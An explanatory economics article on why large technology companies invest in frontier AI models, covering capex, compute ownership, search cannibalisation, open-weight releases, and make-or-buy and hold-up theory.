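# How large technology companies decide how much to invest in frontier AI, and what that does to their priorities and releases

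## What does it mean for a technology company to depend on AI models?

Alphabet (the parent company of Google), Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Apple are diversified technology companies. Each develops or funds artificial intelligence (AI) models, but earns most of its revenue from other products and services, such as advertising, online retail, cloud computing, office software and phones. AI-only developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), earn almost all of their revenue from their models. Over the past few years, the diversified companies have put AI models into most of their main products, and all but Apple are now among the largest spenders on AI hardware.

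A model here is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers rather than rules written by a programmer. Developers set those numbers through training, in which the network processes huge amounts of text, images and computer code, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference. The developer pays a large sum once to train each model and a small amount each time a user asks a question, so with a billion users, inference can cost more in total than training. Both require compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, but Google also designs its own, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time, so a model can lose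 that status when more capable ones appear.

When a company buys chips, networking equipment or a data centre, it records the purchase as capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on assets that last for years.

Product dependence is how much a company's revenue would fall if its products lacked access to competitive AI models. It varies widely, even within one company. A search engine that answers questions worse than ChatGPT will lose some of its users, but an online shop will sell about as much printer paper whichever model wrote the product description.

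### How one model reaches many products

Google is the clearest example of this route. Its researchers first train a large base model, which can continue a piece of text but makes a poor assistant. They then train it to follow instructions, using examples of good answers and tasks with checkable results. Engineers then produce cheaper versions, often by distillation, which means training a smaller model to reproduce the larger one's outputs. The smaller model is less capable but costs a fraction as much to run.

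That fraction decides which products can use it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a page of search results earns 3 cents in advertising. A large model that needs 2 cents of compute per answer would use up two-thirds of that income, while a distilled one at 0.2 cents would use a fifteenth. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), described a range built along these lines: a Pro model in testing, cheaper Flash and Flash-Lite models on sale, a version of Flash for finding security flaws, and a family of open models, Gemma, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. He called Flash the "workhorse" of the range because it balanced performance and cost. He also reported that Google had cut the cost of an answer in AI Mode, its conversational form of search, to the lowest level since launch.

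Google uses the same family of models, Gemini, across its products. Gemini models write the AI Overviews that appear above search results and the replies in AI Mode, which had passed a billion monthly users by July. They also answer questions about individual videos on YouTube, where more than 140 million people used the feature in June, and run inside Google Workspace, the company's office software. Outside developers pay to send requests to the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. API traffic rose from 16 billion tokens a minute in the spring to 22 billion in July (a token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than a word). By October it had reached nearly 32 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

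In *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, Haynes (2026) interprets the company's October remarks as a sign that AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional search are merging into a single product. If that is right, it will soon make little sense to ask how much of Google Search depends on AI.

Microsoft sells the use of its models mainly through Copilot, an assistant for office tasks and programming. In October it also added features to Windows that let people work with AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that Copilot had 30 million paid seats by mid-2026, up from 20 million a quarter earlier.

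Advertising complicates the question because it relies on a different kind of AI model. Meta and Google choose which posts and adverts to show with recommender systems, which predict what a given person will click on or watch. Some of these models are large and expensive, and they borrow techniques from language models, but they are separate systems with a separate purpose. A company could have superb recommenders and a mediocre chatbot, and its advertising revenue might still look healthy for years.

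### Where a weak model would hurt

Companies do not report a figure for how much their products depend on AI models, so the last column of the table below is an inference from how each company earns its money.

| Company | Main sources of revenue | What runs on AI models | Where a weak model would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Search advertising, YouTube, cloud computing | Search answers, the Gemini app, Workspace, model sales to developers | Search first, if people take their questions elsewhere; then cloud sales of Gemini |
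| Microsoft | Cloud computing (Azure), office software, Windows | Copilot, programming tools, models sold through Azure | Office subscriptions and the Copilot fees on top of them |
| Amazon | Online retail, cloud computing (AWS), advertising | Models sold through AWS, the Alexa assistant, shopping tools | AWS, if customers go where better models are on offer; retail much less |
| Meta | Advertising on Facebook and Instagram | Recommenders, the Meta AI assistant | Slowly, through lost attention; a weak recommender would hurt at once |
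| Apple | iPhones and other devices, the App Store and other services | The Siri assistant, writing and photo features | Device sales, over several replacement cycles |

The sums at stake vary as much as the ways a business can depend on AI models. Search and related advertising brought Alphabet $63.35 billion of its $127.58 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and the cloud business brought in another $30.71 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Pichai told investors in *Q4 earnings call* that YouTube's revenue from advertising and subscriptions passed $60 billion in 2025. If a weak model cost Google Search a tenth of its revenue, Alphabet would lose about $6.3 billion a quarter, though nobody outside the company knows whether a tenth is the right fraction. So far, search revenue has grown, rising 12 percent from a year earlier.

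Microsoft leans further towards cloud computing. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*, notes that the company published Azure's quarterly revenue for the first time in October, and that it was a little over a third of the total. The consumer side is shrinking. In Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results, which cover the same months, revenue from Windows licences and devices fell 22 percent, while subscriptions to the business version of its office software grew 17 percent. Copilot is therefore an add-on to a part of the company that is still growing, and customers who found it poor could stop paying for it and keep Word and Excel.

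Having a good model is different from owning the best one, and the difference is clearest in the cloud business. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have the data centres and the customers, and they earn a good deal by selling access to models that other companies made. Epoch AI, a research group that measures the inputs to AI progress, reports some of the terms in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI used to receive only 20 percent of the revenue when Microsoft hosted its models for customers, and since the two renegotiated in April 2026 it has received none. Anthropic reportedly gives up about half of its gross margin on sales made through cloud partners.

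Amazon's cloud business can gain from AI even without selling any models. Amazon executives told investors in October that customers who spend on AI also buy more ordinary storage, networking and processing. This gives Amazon a strong reason to offer excellent models on AWS, but less reason to build them itself.

Google Search needs answers that are fast, accurate and cheap enough to give away, and Google mostly uses Flash, which is not its most capable model, to provide them. The model only has to be one that users do not find worse than the alternatives. That standard is close to the frontier for programming, where customers compare results daily, and probably far below it for summarising an email.

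### What the companies spend

It is easier to establish how much large technology companies are spending than what the spending is for. Charles Fitzgerald, who follows the cloud companies' accounts, puts the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year before. The figures in the table come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), except Microsoft's quarterly figure, which comes from Herrera.

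| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | First guidance for 2026 | Guidance in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

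These amounts are extraordinary relative to revenue. Capex for the quarter was 40 percent of revenue at Alphabet and 49 percent at Microsoft, and at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta it exceeded the cash that the business brought in. The companies have mostly raised their guidance through the year. Alphabet started at $175 billion to $185 billion in its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion in October, but it blamed late deliveries of capacity from other firms and said demand still exceeded supply. Alphabet expects a significant increase in 2027, and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks a combined total of a trillion dollars is likely.

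The four figures measure slightly different things. Amazon's quarterly total includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases, but its guidance for the year covers only cash spending.

### Why capex is a poor measure of frontier investment

Most of the $720 billion pays for things other than competing to build the most capable model.

Capex covers more than computers. Alphabet spent about 65 percent of its third-quarter technical infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment, which have useful lives of around six years, and the rest on data centres, which can last up to forty. AWS accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65 percent, of Amazon's $78.7 billion, and the company's other businesses accounted for the rest.

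Big technology companies also depend on AI models through their cloud customers. Anthropic has committed to spending at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's compute between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Amazon has filled a campus in Indiana with roughly 700,000 of its own Trainium2 chips, mainly or wholly for Anthropic's use. Cloud partners own virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic run on, so some of the big companies' capex pays for other firms' frontier models. Herrera observes that Microsoft has struggled to balance its partners' needs against those of its own model development.

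Recommender systems take another large share. Early in 2025 Meta said that most of its capex that year would go to its "core business", which covers recommenders along with spending unrelated to AI. Epoch AI shows that this statement is consistent with very different splits. If 70 percent of the capex was for AI and the core business took 51 percent of the total, then recommenders would get 21 percent, generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) would get 49 percent, and the other 30 percent would be the core business's non-AI spending. If the core business took 80 percent instead, generative AI would get 20 percent. A company can also change how it uses compute after buying it. Meta told investors in October 2025 that any compute its frontier work turned out not to need could go to the core business, which could profitably use much more than it had.

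Inference blurs the picture further, because a chip that answers search queries today may train a model next month.

Capex also omits most researchers' salaries, which companies book as operating costs, and the compute that companies rent. Meta has signed cloud contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, among others. It is also putting up only a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029.

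### Who owns the compute, and who uses it

Counting chips addresses the question more directly than counting dollars. Epoch AI converts every AI chip into "H100 equivalents" by comparing its theoretical top speed with that of Nvidia's H100, a standard chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion ignores differences in memory and software, so it gives only a rough common unit.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the database and cloud company Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned the most, the equivalent of about five million H100 chips, largely because of its TPUs.

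Use looks different. The estimates below, also for the end of 2025, cover research, training and inference together.

| Developer | Where its compute comes from | Central estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rented, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | Rented, chiefly from Amazon and Google | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
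| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta, with a little rented | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | SpaceX, with a little rented | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |

Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, used less than a third of the compute that Google owned. This was partly because of delays in getting chips running. Epoch AI estimates that only about 69 percent of Google's chips were installed and running. DeepMind used around 46 percent of those, and the cloud business and Google's other systems used the rest. Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI rented, but it is unclear whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more compute available.

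The central estimates for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. The world had between 12 and 16 million in operation, depending on how long new chips wait for installation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five labs probably used less than half of the total. Assuming the shorter wait, their share is closer to two-fifths.

These estimates are not equally reliable. The OpenAI figure is based on the data-centre power capacity the company published, and a separate calculation from its reported cloud bills gives almost the same result. The Anthropic figure comes mainly from a memo that OpenAI, its rival, wrote for investors. For DeepMind, Epoch AI had one firm disclosure, that about half of Google's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025, and it admits to "significant guesswork" about the rest. Meta doesn't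 publish how it divides its compute, so Epoch AI relied on a judgement it calls "vibe-sy" to estimate that Meta's frontier laboratory has 52 percent of the company's working chips, with a range from 33 to 81 percent.

The definition is also loose. DeepMind's total includes the compute used to generate AI Overviews, which one could equally count as a running cost of Google Search. There is no estimate for Microsoft or Amazon. Epoch AI says it knows little about the size of their own frontier efforts, and those two companies account for more than half of the spending planned for 2026.

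## Why would such a company want the most capable models?

A company with many products can use one model in all of them, so it gains more from improving that model than a smaller company would. Economists call this cost spreading. The standard account is Wesley Cohen and Steven Klepper's *A Reprise of Size and R&D* (1996), which tried to explain why research spending in most industries rises roughly in proportion to a firm's sales. An improvement costs the same to develop whether the firm applies it to a thousand units of output or a million, but the total benefit grows with each unit.

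Suppose a better model costs $1 billion to develop and raises revenue by 1 percent. A company with $400 billion in annual sales would gain $4 billion a year, while one with $20 billion would gain $200 million. If all the extra revenue were profit, the larger company would get its money back in three months. The smaller one would need five years, and models become outdated much faster than that.

Returns also shrink as spending grows. Suppose the first $1 billion raises revenue by 1 percent, the second by another 0.5 percent and the third by another 0.25 percent, and the company keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar of revenue after costs. Over one year, the three steps bring the large company $2.4 billion, $1.2 billion and $0.6 billion, so it should pay for only the first two. The small company would get $120 million from the first step, so it should not take it.

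The large company has then spent $2 billion on a 1.5 percent gain, a lower average return than it got from the first billion alone. Cohen and Klepper used this to explain why large firms tend to produce fewer innovations per dollar of research than small ones. In their model, this happens even without bureaucratic waste, because a large firm can profit from projects that would lose money for a small one.

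Rijo reports that Alphabet's shared AI research costs rose 71 percent, to $7.7 billion, in the third quarter of 2026. That was about 6 percent of Alphabet's revenue for the quarter. A company with annual sales of $20 billion would use up a full year's revenue in under eight months if it spent $7.7 billion a quarter.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the obvious counterexamples, since both train frontier models on far less revenue than Alphabet's. Cohen and Klepper assumed that a firm profits from an innovation mainly by using it in its own output, and that the firm doesn't expect to grow much as a result. Neither assumption holds for AI-only developers. They sell access to their models to thousands of other businesses, which spreads the cost over those businesses' sales too, and their investors expect rapid growth. Cost spreading therefore explains why a good model is worth more to Alphabet than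 to a small software firm, but it doesn't give Alphabet much of an advantage over OpenAI.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, apply similar reasoning to the whole market. They argue that training a large model is expensive but running it is cheap, so the average cost of an answer falls as the number of users grows. One company can also make several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies could make one each. They expected one company or a few to produce the most capable models, and so far it has been a few. Their assumption that running a model is cheap looks weaker now that single products serve AI answers to a billion people.

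### Profiting from a model that others can match

Cohen and Klepper's argument leaves out the possibility that a competitor soon has an equally good model. David Teece had addressed this problem a decade earlier, in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986). He argued that the profit from an invention often goes to whoever owns the complementary assets, meaning the other things a firm needs to sell it, such as factories, a sales force, a brand and existing customers. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) retell the classic example in *Going Headless?*. The British company EMI developed the CT scanner, but the value went to GE and Siemens, which already had the factories, hospital sales teams and service networks.

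Patents, secrecy or a long head start can protect an inventor who owns little else from being copied. Without them, the owner of the complementary assets usually profits most. AI models are poorly protected, because several laboratories can train models of similar capability and a lead rarely lasts long.

Teece also distinguished assets by how closely they are tied to the invention. A generic asset, such as a delivery lorry, is available to anyone. A cospecialised asset and the invention depend on each other, so the inventor cannot easily bypass the asset's owner. Google's advertising business is close to cospecialised with its AI answers. Free answers earn nothing without advertisers, who will leave if people stop asking Google questions.

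A company without data centres cannot count on renting the compute it needs in 2026. Even Google, which owns the most AI chips, was still "supply constrained" in July, as Pichai told investors. This makes it doubtful that anyone can rent compute, which is Hydari and Muzaffar's reason for classing it as generic.

The Gemini app's growth gives some support to Teece's argument. The app went from 650 million monthly users to over a billion in the year to October 2026. Rijo cites estimates by Comscore, a firm that measures internet use, that Gemini's share of the questions Americans sent to seven AI assistants rose from 17 percent in January to 30 percent in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70 percent to 50. Google can advertise Gemini on the world's most used search page and build it into Android phones, which OpenAI cannot do. But Gemini's models also improved over the period, and Comscore did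 not publish its panel sizes or margins of error, so nobody can say how much of the shift came from distribution.

Complementary assets make a good model more profitable, but they weaken the case for having the best one. GE and Siemens profited from the CT scanner without having invented it. A company with a billion users can let others take the risk of going first and then match them, as long as it can catch up before its users leave.

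Customers may leave sooner than the company expects. Hydari and Muzaffar warn that general-purpose AI agents can take over receiving customers' requests, and can then choose which other services to use or imitate. They are writing about specialist software for lawyers, accountants and similar professions, but search engines face the same danger. Someone who plans a holiday in ChatGPT sees none of Google's adverts, even if ChatGPT consults a search engine.

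### Replacing a product before a rival does

An established company has a reason to delay a product that would compete with its existing ones. If Google answers a question directly, the user may not click on an advert, so the new product takes sales from the old one, which is known as cannibalisation. Kenneth Arrow described this incentive in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A monopolist gains less from an innovation than a newcomer would, because the innovation partly replaces profits the monopolist already had. Economists now call this the replacement effect.

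Richard Gilbert and David Newbery's *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) argues that Arrow's comparison changes when a rival could innovate instead. The invented profit figures below illustrate both arguments and exclude the cost of the innovation.

| Who innovates | Incumbent earns | Rival earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The incumbent | 110 | 0 | 110 |
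| The rival | 60 | 40 | 100 |

If the incumbent faces no rival, it compares the 110 it would earn with the innovation to the 100 it already earns, so it will pay at most 10. If a rival will certainly innovate when the incumbent doesn't, the incumbent compares 110 with the 60 it would earn after the rival innovates, so it will pay up to 50. The rival will pay up to 40. Gilbert and Newbery treated the innovation as a patent that goes to the highest bidder, so the incumbent wins it.

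The incumbent outbids the rival when 110 − 60 is greater than 40, which means its profit as the only seller (110) must exceed the two firms' combined profit as competitors (60 + 40). This is usually true when the two products are close substitutes, because competition forces prices down and some of the profit goes to customers. It can be false when the rival's product attracts new customers. If the rival could earn 55 instead of 40, the combined profit would be 115, and the rival would outbid the incumbent.

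The incumbent must also believe that the rival is likely to innovate. Let *p* be the probability that the rival innovates if the incumbent does not. Without innovating, the incumbent expects to earn 60*p* + 100(1 − *p*), or 100 − 40*p*. Innovation is therefore worth 10 + 40*p* to the incumbent. That exceeds the rival's 40 only when *p* is above 75 percent, so an incumbent that estimates *p* at 50 percent will pay no more than 30 and lose the auction.

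Jennifer Reinganum found another exception in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983). In her model, firms spend money to innovate sooner, but the date of success is uncertain and no auction decides who gets the innovation. The incumbent keeps collecting its old profits until somebody succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry. When the innovation is big enough to give the winner the whole market, the challenger spends more than the incumbent.

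A more basic difference between AI models and the patent in Gilbert and Newbery's story is that Google cannot stop OpenAI from having a chatbot by building one first. Suppose the rival already has the product, and the incumbent would earn 75 by matching it or 60 by doing nothing. Matching is worth 15, which is more than the 10 at stake when there was no threat. It is much less than the 50 that pre-emption was worth, because the incumbent is limiting a loss that has already begun. When several large companies each defend themselves this way, their combined spending can exceed the value of what they are defending.

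### Google Search as a test of cannibalisation

Google's history before ChatGPT fits Arrow's argument. Vipra and Korinek note that researchers at Google developed the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Yet it was OpenAI that released the first chatbot with a mass audience, in November 2022. Google's search business was already very profitable and had no serious challenger, so Google had little to gain from replacing it with a chatbot. But the delay has other possible explanations. Early chatbots invented facts, which could have hurt Google's reputation for accuracy, and each answer cost far more to produce than a page of links.

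After ChatGPT's release, researchers could measure the threat to search engines. The marketing researcher Nicolas Padilla and colleagues studied the desktop browsing of more than a million Americans in 2022 and 2023. They compared the 2,041 who had started to use a chatbot regularly with others who had not yet started. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, the new users searched as much as before for about five months, and then their use of search engines fell to 21.7 percent below its earlier average.

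Most of the decline was in questions, meaning searches with words such as "how" or "why". People kept searching for websites by name, and many search adverts appear beside those searches, so the number of search adverts they saw held steady. The early chatbots therefore reduced the number of Google searches without reducing Google's income much. The study covers early adopters and much weaker models than today's, so it is a poor guide to the size of the loss in 2026. It is still better evidence than a company's own statements because it includes what people did when they left Google.

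Google responded by putting AI answers into search. AI Overviews came first, and AI Mode opened to all American users in May 2025 and to most other countries that October. From the start, executives said these features added searches rather than just replacing old ones. Google reported that queries grew faster in the third quarter of 2025 than in the second, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*, and that AI Mode had 75 million daily users. A year later, Pichai said query growth was the fastest in five years.

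Search revenue grew 14.5 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*). Growth then slowed to 17 percent in the second quarter and 12 percent in the third. Revenue hardly changed between those two quarters, going from $63.3 billion to $63.35 billion.

Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors that one reason search growth slowed was the "lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode", meaning that a search in AI Mode brings in less money than an ordinary one. Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026), which reposts a report from The Register, presents this as the cause of the slowdown. Two other accounts are more careful, probably rightly. Southern (2026), in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*, calls it one of the reasons Google gave, and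 Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*, describes it as a contributing factor.

Figures from Alphabet's quarterly filing indicate that the slowdown came from clicks, not prices. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that paid clicks, the number of times people clicked on an advert, rose 8 percent in the third quarter from a year earlier. They rose 11 percent over the first nine months, which implies growth of roughly 12 or 13 percent in the first half. The average price of a click rose 4 percent over both the quarter and the nine months. Together, the third-quarter rises in clicks and price come to about 12 percent, which accounts for all of the quarter's revenue growth.

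Growth in searches sped up, then, while growth in clicks on adverts slowed. Cannibalisation would produce this pattern, but other things could too. The measure of paid clicks also includes adverts in Gmail, Google Maps and the Play app store. Pichai has also said that search use reached a record during the football World Cup, which ran into July, and a search for a match score is not worth much to an advertiser. Google did not publish the rate of query growth, so outsiders cannot work out whether clicks per search fell or only grew more slowly.

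Investors reacted as if the cannibalisation were serious. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 percent on 29 October, their worst day since the company listed in 2004. Google still introduced adverts in AI Mode in ten more countries that week, according to *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026). The only hint of a retreat was one user's screenshot of a search bar without the AI Mode button, which may have come from a routine test. Pichai described the company's approach as building the experience first, "followed by monetization".

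A company that accepts lower revenue per search to keep its users is behaving as a threatened company would under Gilbert and Newbery's argument. It is much harder to establish whether the decision was profitable.

### What the company's figures leave out

Schindler also told investors that most AI Mode queries are "incremental", meaning people would not otherwise have made them on Google. This could be true without AI Mode paying for itself. For example, 100 ordinary searches at 3 cents each would earn Google $3.00. If people instead made 85 ordinary searches and 40 AI Mode searches at 1 cent each, 25 of the 40 would be new, so Schindler's claim would hold, but revenue would fall to $2.95.

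| Situation | Ordinary searches | AI Mode searches | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI Mode | 85 | 40 | $2.95 |
| Without AI Mode, nobody leaves Google | 100 | 0 | $3.00 |
| Without AI Mode, 20 searches move to a chatbot | 80 | 0 | $2.40 |

Google loses 5 cents by offering AI Mode if nobody would have left without it, and gains 55 cents if 20 of the searches would have gone to ChatGPT. With these numbers, AI Mode raises revenue once it keeps two searches in every hundred from leaving, although the cost of generating the answers would raise that threshold. Google's published figures describe only the first row. The comparison depends on the other two rows, which no record of revenue or queries can show because they describe what would have happened if Google had not released AI Mode.

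Google can get closer to an answer than outsiders can, because it could withhold AI Mode from a random group of users and compare their searches with everyone else's. But a short experiment would probably mislead it. The people in Padilla and colleagues' study took about twenty weeks to change their habits, so a test of a month or two would have found almost no effect. Even a long experiment would miss some of what Google most wants to know, such as whether people tell their friends to use ChatGPT instead.

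### Giving a model away

Some companies that spend heavily on models publish the weights, which are the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run the models. The usual explanation involves complements, which are products that people use together, such as printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people want more of the other. The programmer and writer Joel Spolsky applied this to software in *Strategy Letter V* (2002), arguing that smart companies try to turn the complements of their products into cheap commodities.

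Suppose a business will pay up to $100 for an AI service that needs both a model and rented compute. If the model's developer charges $40, a cloud company can charge at most $60 for the compute. If the model is free, the limit rises to $100. Competition between cloud companies will return some of the extra $40 to the customer, but the cloud company is still better off as long as it earns little from selling models itself.

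Meta had no such sales to lose when it began releasing its Llama models. It gave the first to researchers in early 2023. That July it published Llama 2, a set of models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and allowed commercial use as well. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, which affected only Meta's largest rivals.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained why the company releases its Llama models openly in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", and that he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed technology. He also compared Llama with Meta's earlier release of its data-centre designs. Other firms had adopted those designs, suppliers had standardised on them, and Meta had saved billions. These reasons are believable because they closely fit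 the company's interests. Cheap models also help people make more posts, videos and adverts, and Meta earns its money from showing them.

In a memo that leaked in May 2023, a senior engineer at Google argued that nothing protected Google or OpenAI from open competitors, and that "owning the open-source ecosystem" was the way to win. Vipra and Korinek disagreed about the most capable models, because they thought few companies could afford to train them, but they agreed that large companies had an incentive to dominate open models as well.

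Meta has since become more selective about which models it releases openly. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it published, citing safety. When Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, in April 2026, it kept the weights private and said it hoped to open later versions. Safety may well be part of the explanation, but the commercial case for openness had also weakened. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars to catch up with its rivals helps them a great deal by publishing the result.

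Amazon now has a stronger position than Meta among American companies that publish model weights. Its Ergo was the best American model available for download in early December 2026, about six months behind the best closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A free model suits a company that rents out compute, as in the $100 example. Amazon's incentive is somewhat mixed, because it also takes a share of Anthropic's model sales through AWS, which it loses when a customer switches to Ergo.

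Google has published its small Gemma models, which people have downloaded more than 900 million times, but it charges for its larger Gemini models. A model that runs on a phone takes few customers from Gemini, so Google can use Gemma to attract developers and still earn money from Gemini.

A company can make a complement cheap without building the world's best model. An open model six months behind the frontier will still force the sellers of better models to lower their prices for ordinary work. This motive can justify a large research budget, but it gives a company little reason to spend the extra money needed to reach the frontier.

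### When a good-enough model will do

That objection applies to the other motives too. In the cost-spreading example, a better model raised revenue by 1 percent, but the company should compare the best model with the next best one available. Suppose a model from a year ago would have raised revenue by 0.9 percent. The frontier model then adds only 0.1 percent, or $400 million for the company with $400 billion in sales, and spending $1 billion to develop it no longer looks worthwhile.

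Google's choices suggest that many uses do not need its best models. Rijo reports that since 9 October, people with free Gemini accounts have had access only to Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in the app. Consumers need a paid plan to use Gemini 4 Argon, a more capable model that came out four days later. Google at first limited Gemini 4 Carbon, which Pichai called its strongest frontier model, to a group of trusted cybersecurity specialists. The app had a billion users by the end of October, but it is too early to know whether the weaker free model will drive any of them away.

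However, cheap models partly depend on expensive ones. Through distillation, a stronger large model can improve a product that never runs it, which makes the large model more valuable than its direct use suggests. But some companies may not need to train a new large model each time the frontier moves, because a distilled model that satisfies users today may still satisfy them next year.

Agents are the strongest case for greater capability. Pichai said in October that Google would next add features to Search that carry out tasks, such as making bookings and purchases. If a task takes ten steps and any single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete the task about 60 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete it about 90 percent of the time. People would be unlikely to notice that difference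 in accuracy in an email summary, but it can determine whether they trust a product with their money. If agents replace a large share of searches, Google will need a model near the frontier to keep its advertising business, and it has to begin the research before it knows whether that will happen.

A company can rent another company's model for its agents or its email summaries, and that model might serve just as well as its own. The risk is hold-up, meaning that once the company has built its products around a supplier, the supplier can demand worse terms.

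## When does it build its own model, and when does it buy one?

A supplier can force worse terms on a customer only if the customer would lose something by leaving. With AI models, the customer usually loses the work of adapting a product to one model. Its engineers write instructions that suit how the model responds, connect the model to the customer's data and tools, and run thousands of test cases to find out where it fails. A customer that changes models has to repeat much of this work.

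Suppose a maker of office software expects a new assistant to bring in $100 million. An AI developer offers its model for $30 million, and adapting the assistant to it costs another $40 million, so the software company expects a profit of $30 million. Once the company has done the adaptation, the developer raises its price. A rival still offers a similar model for $30 million, but adapting the assistant to that model would cost another $40 million. The company will therefore pay the first developer up to $70 million rather than switch. At that price it keeps $30 million of the revenue, which doesn't cover the $40 million it already spent on adaptation, so the project loses $10 million.

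The developer can raise its price by at most $40 million, the cost of repeating the adaptation. A company that expects such an increase will spend less on adaptation, or design a cruder product that works with any model. Its users are then worse off even if the developer would never have raised the price.

### What a contract leaves open

A long contract at a fixed price is the obvious protection, but such contracts often fail, for reasons Oliver Williamson explained in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). People cannot foresee everything that will matter, and some will exploit gaps in the contract when they can gain from it. A buyer of a standard good can go elsewhere, so this does little harm. The harm is much greater when one side has made investments that are worth little outside the relationship, which Williamson called asset specificity. Firms then tend to bring the activity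 in-house, where a manager can settle a dispute by giving an order. But an in-house team keeps its customer even when its work is mediocre.

A contract for an AI model can set the price per token and the permitted hours of downtime. It is much harder to specify how capable next year's model will be, which requests its safety filters will block, or who gets compute first in a shortage.

Microsoft and OpenAI had this difficulty with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In October 2025, Microsoft announced that its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI (Microsoft, 2025). There is no agreed test for AGI, so the companies decided that an independent panel of experts would verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Six months later, they revised the agreement so that OpenAI's payments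 to Microsoft no longer depended on technical progress.

### Who should own the model

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart took the argument further in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). Bringing an activity in-house does not end hold-up by itself, because employees can bargain and hold back effort much as outside suppliers can. Grossman and Hart argued that ownership changes who decides everything the contract leaves open. The owners of an asset can keep using it if negotiations fail, so they can bargain for more.

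Suppose a software company and a model developer each make an investment and bargain over the proceeds later. Each ends up with what it could have earned alone, plus half of what the two gain by agreeing. The software company can spend $10 million on adaptation that adds $16 million to their joint earnings. It could earn $12 million of that alone if it owned the model, and none of it alone if it didn't. The developer can spend $20 million on research that adds $30 million. It could earn $24 million of that alone, by selling to other customers, if it owned the model, and none of it alone if it didn't.

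| Who owns the model | Adaptation by the software company (costs $10m) | Research by the developer (costs $20m) | Joint gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Would bring it $8m, so it does not invest | Brings it $27m, so it invests | $10m |
| The software company | Brings it $14m, so it invests | Would bring it $15m, so it does not invest | $6m |

Both investments are worth making, but only the company that owns the model will make its investment. With these figures, the developer should own the model because its research is worth more than the software company's adaptation. The software company has to accept the risk of hold-up, because if it bought the developer, the two companies would together lose more from the missing research than they would gain from the adaptation. If the adaptation were worth more, the software company should own the model.

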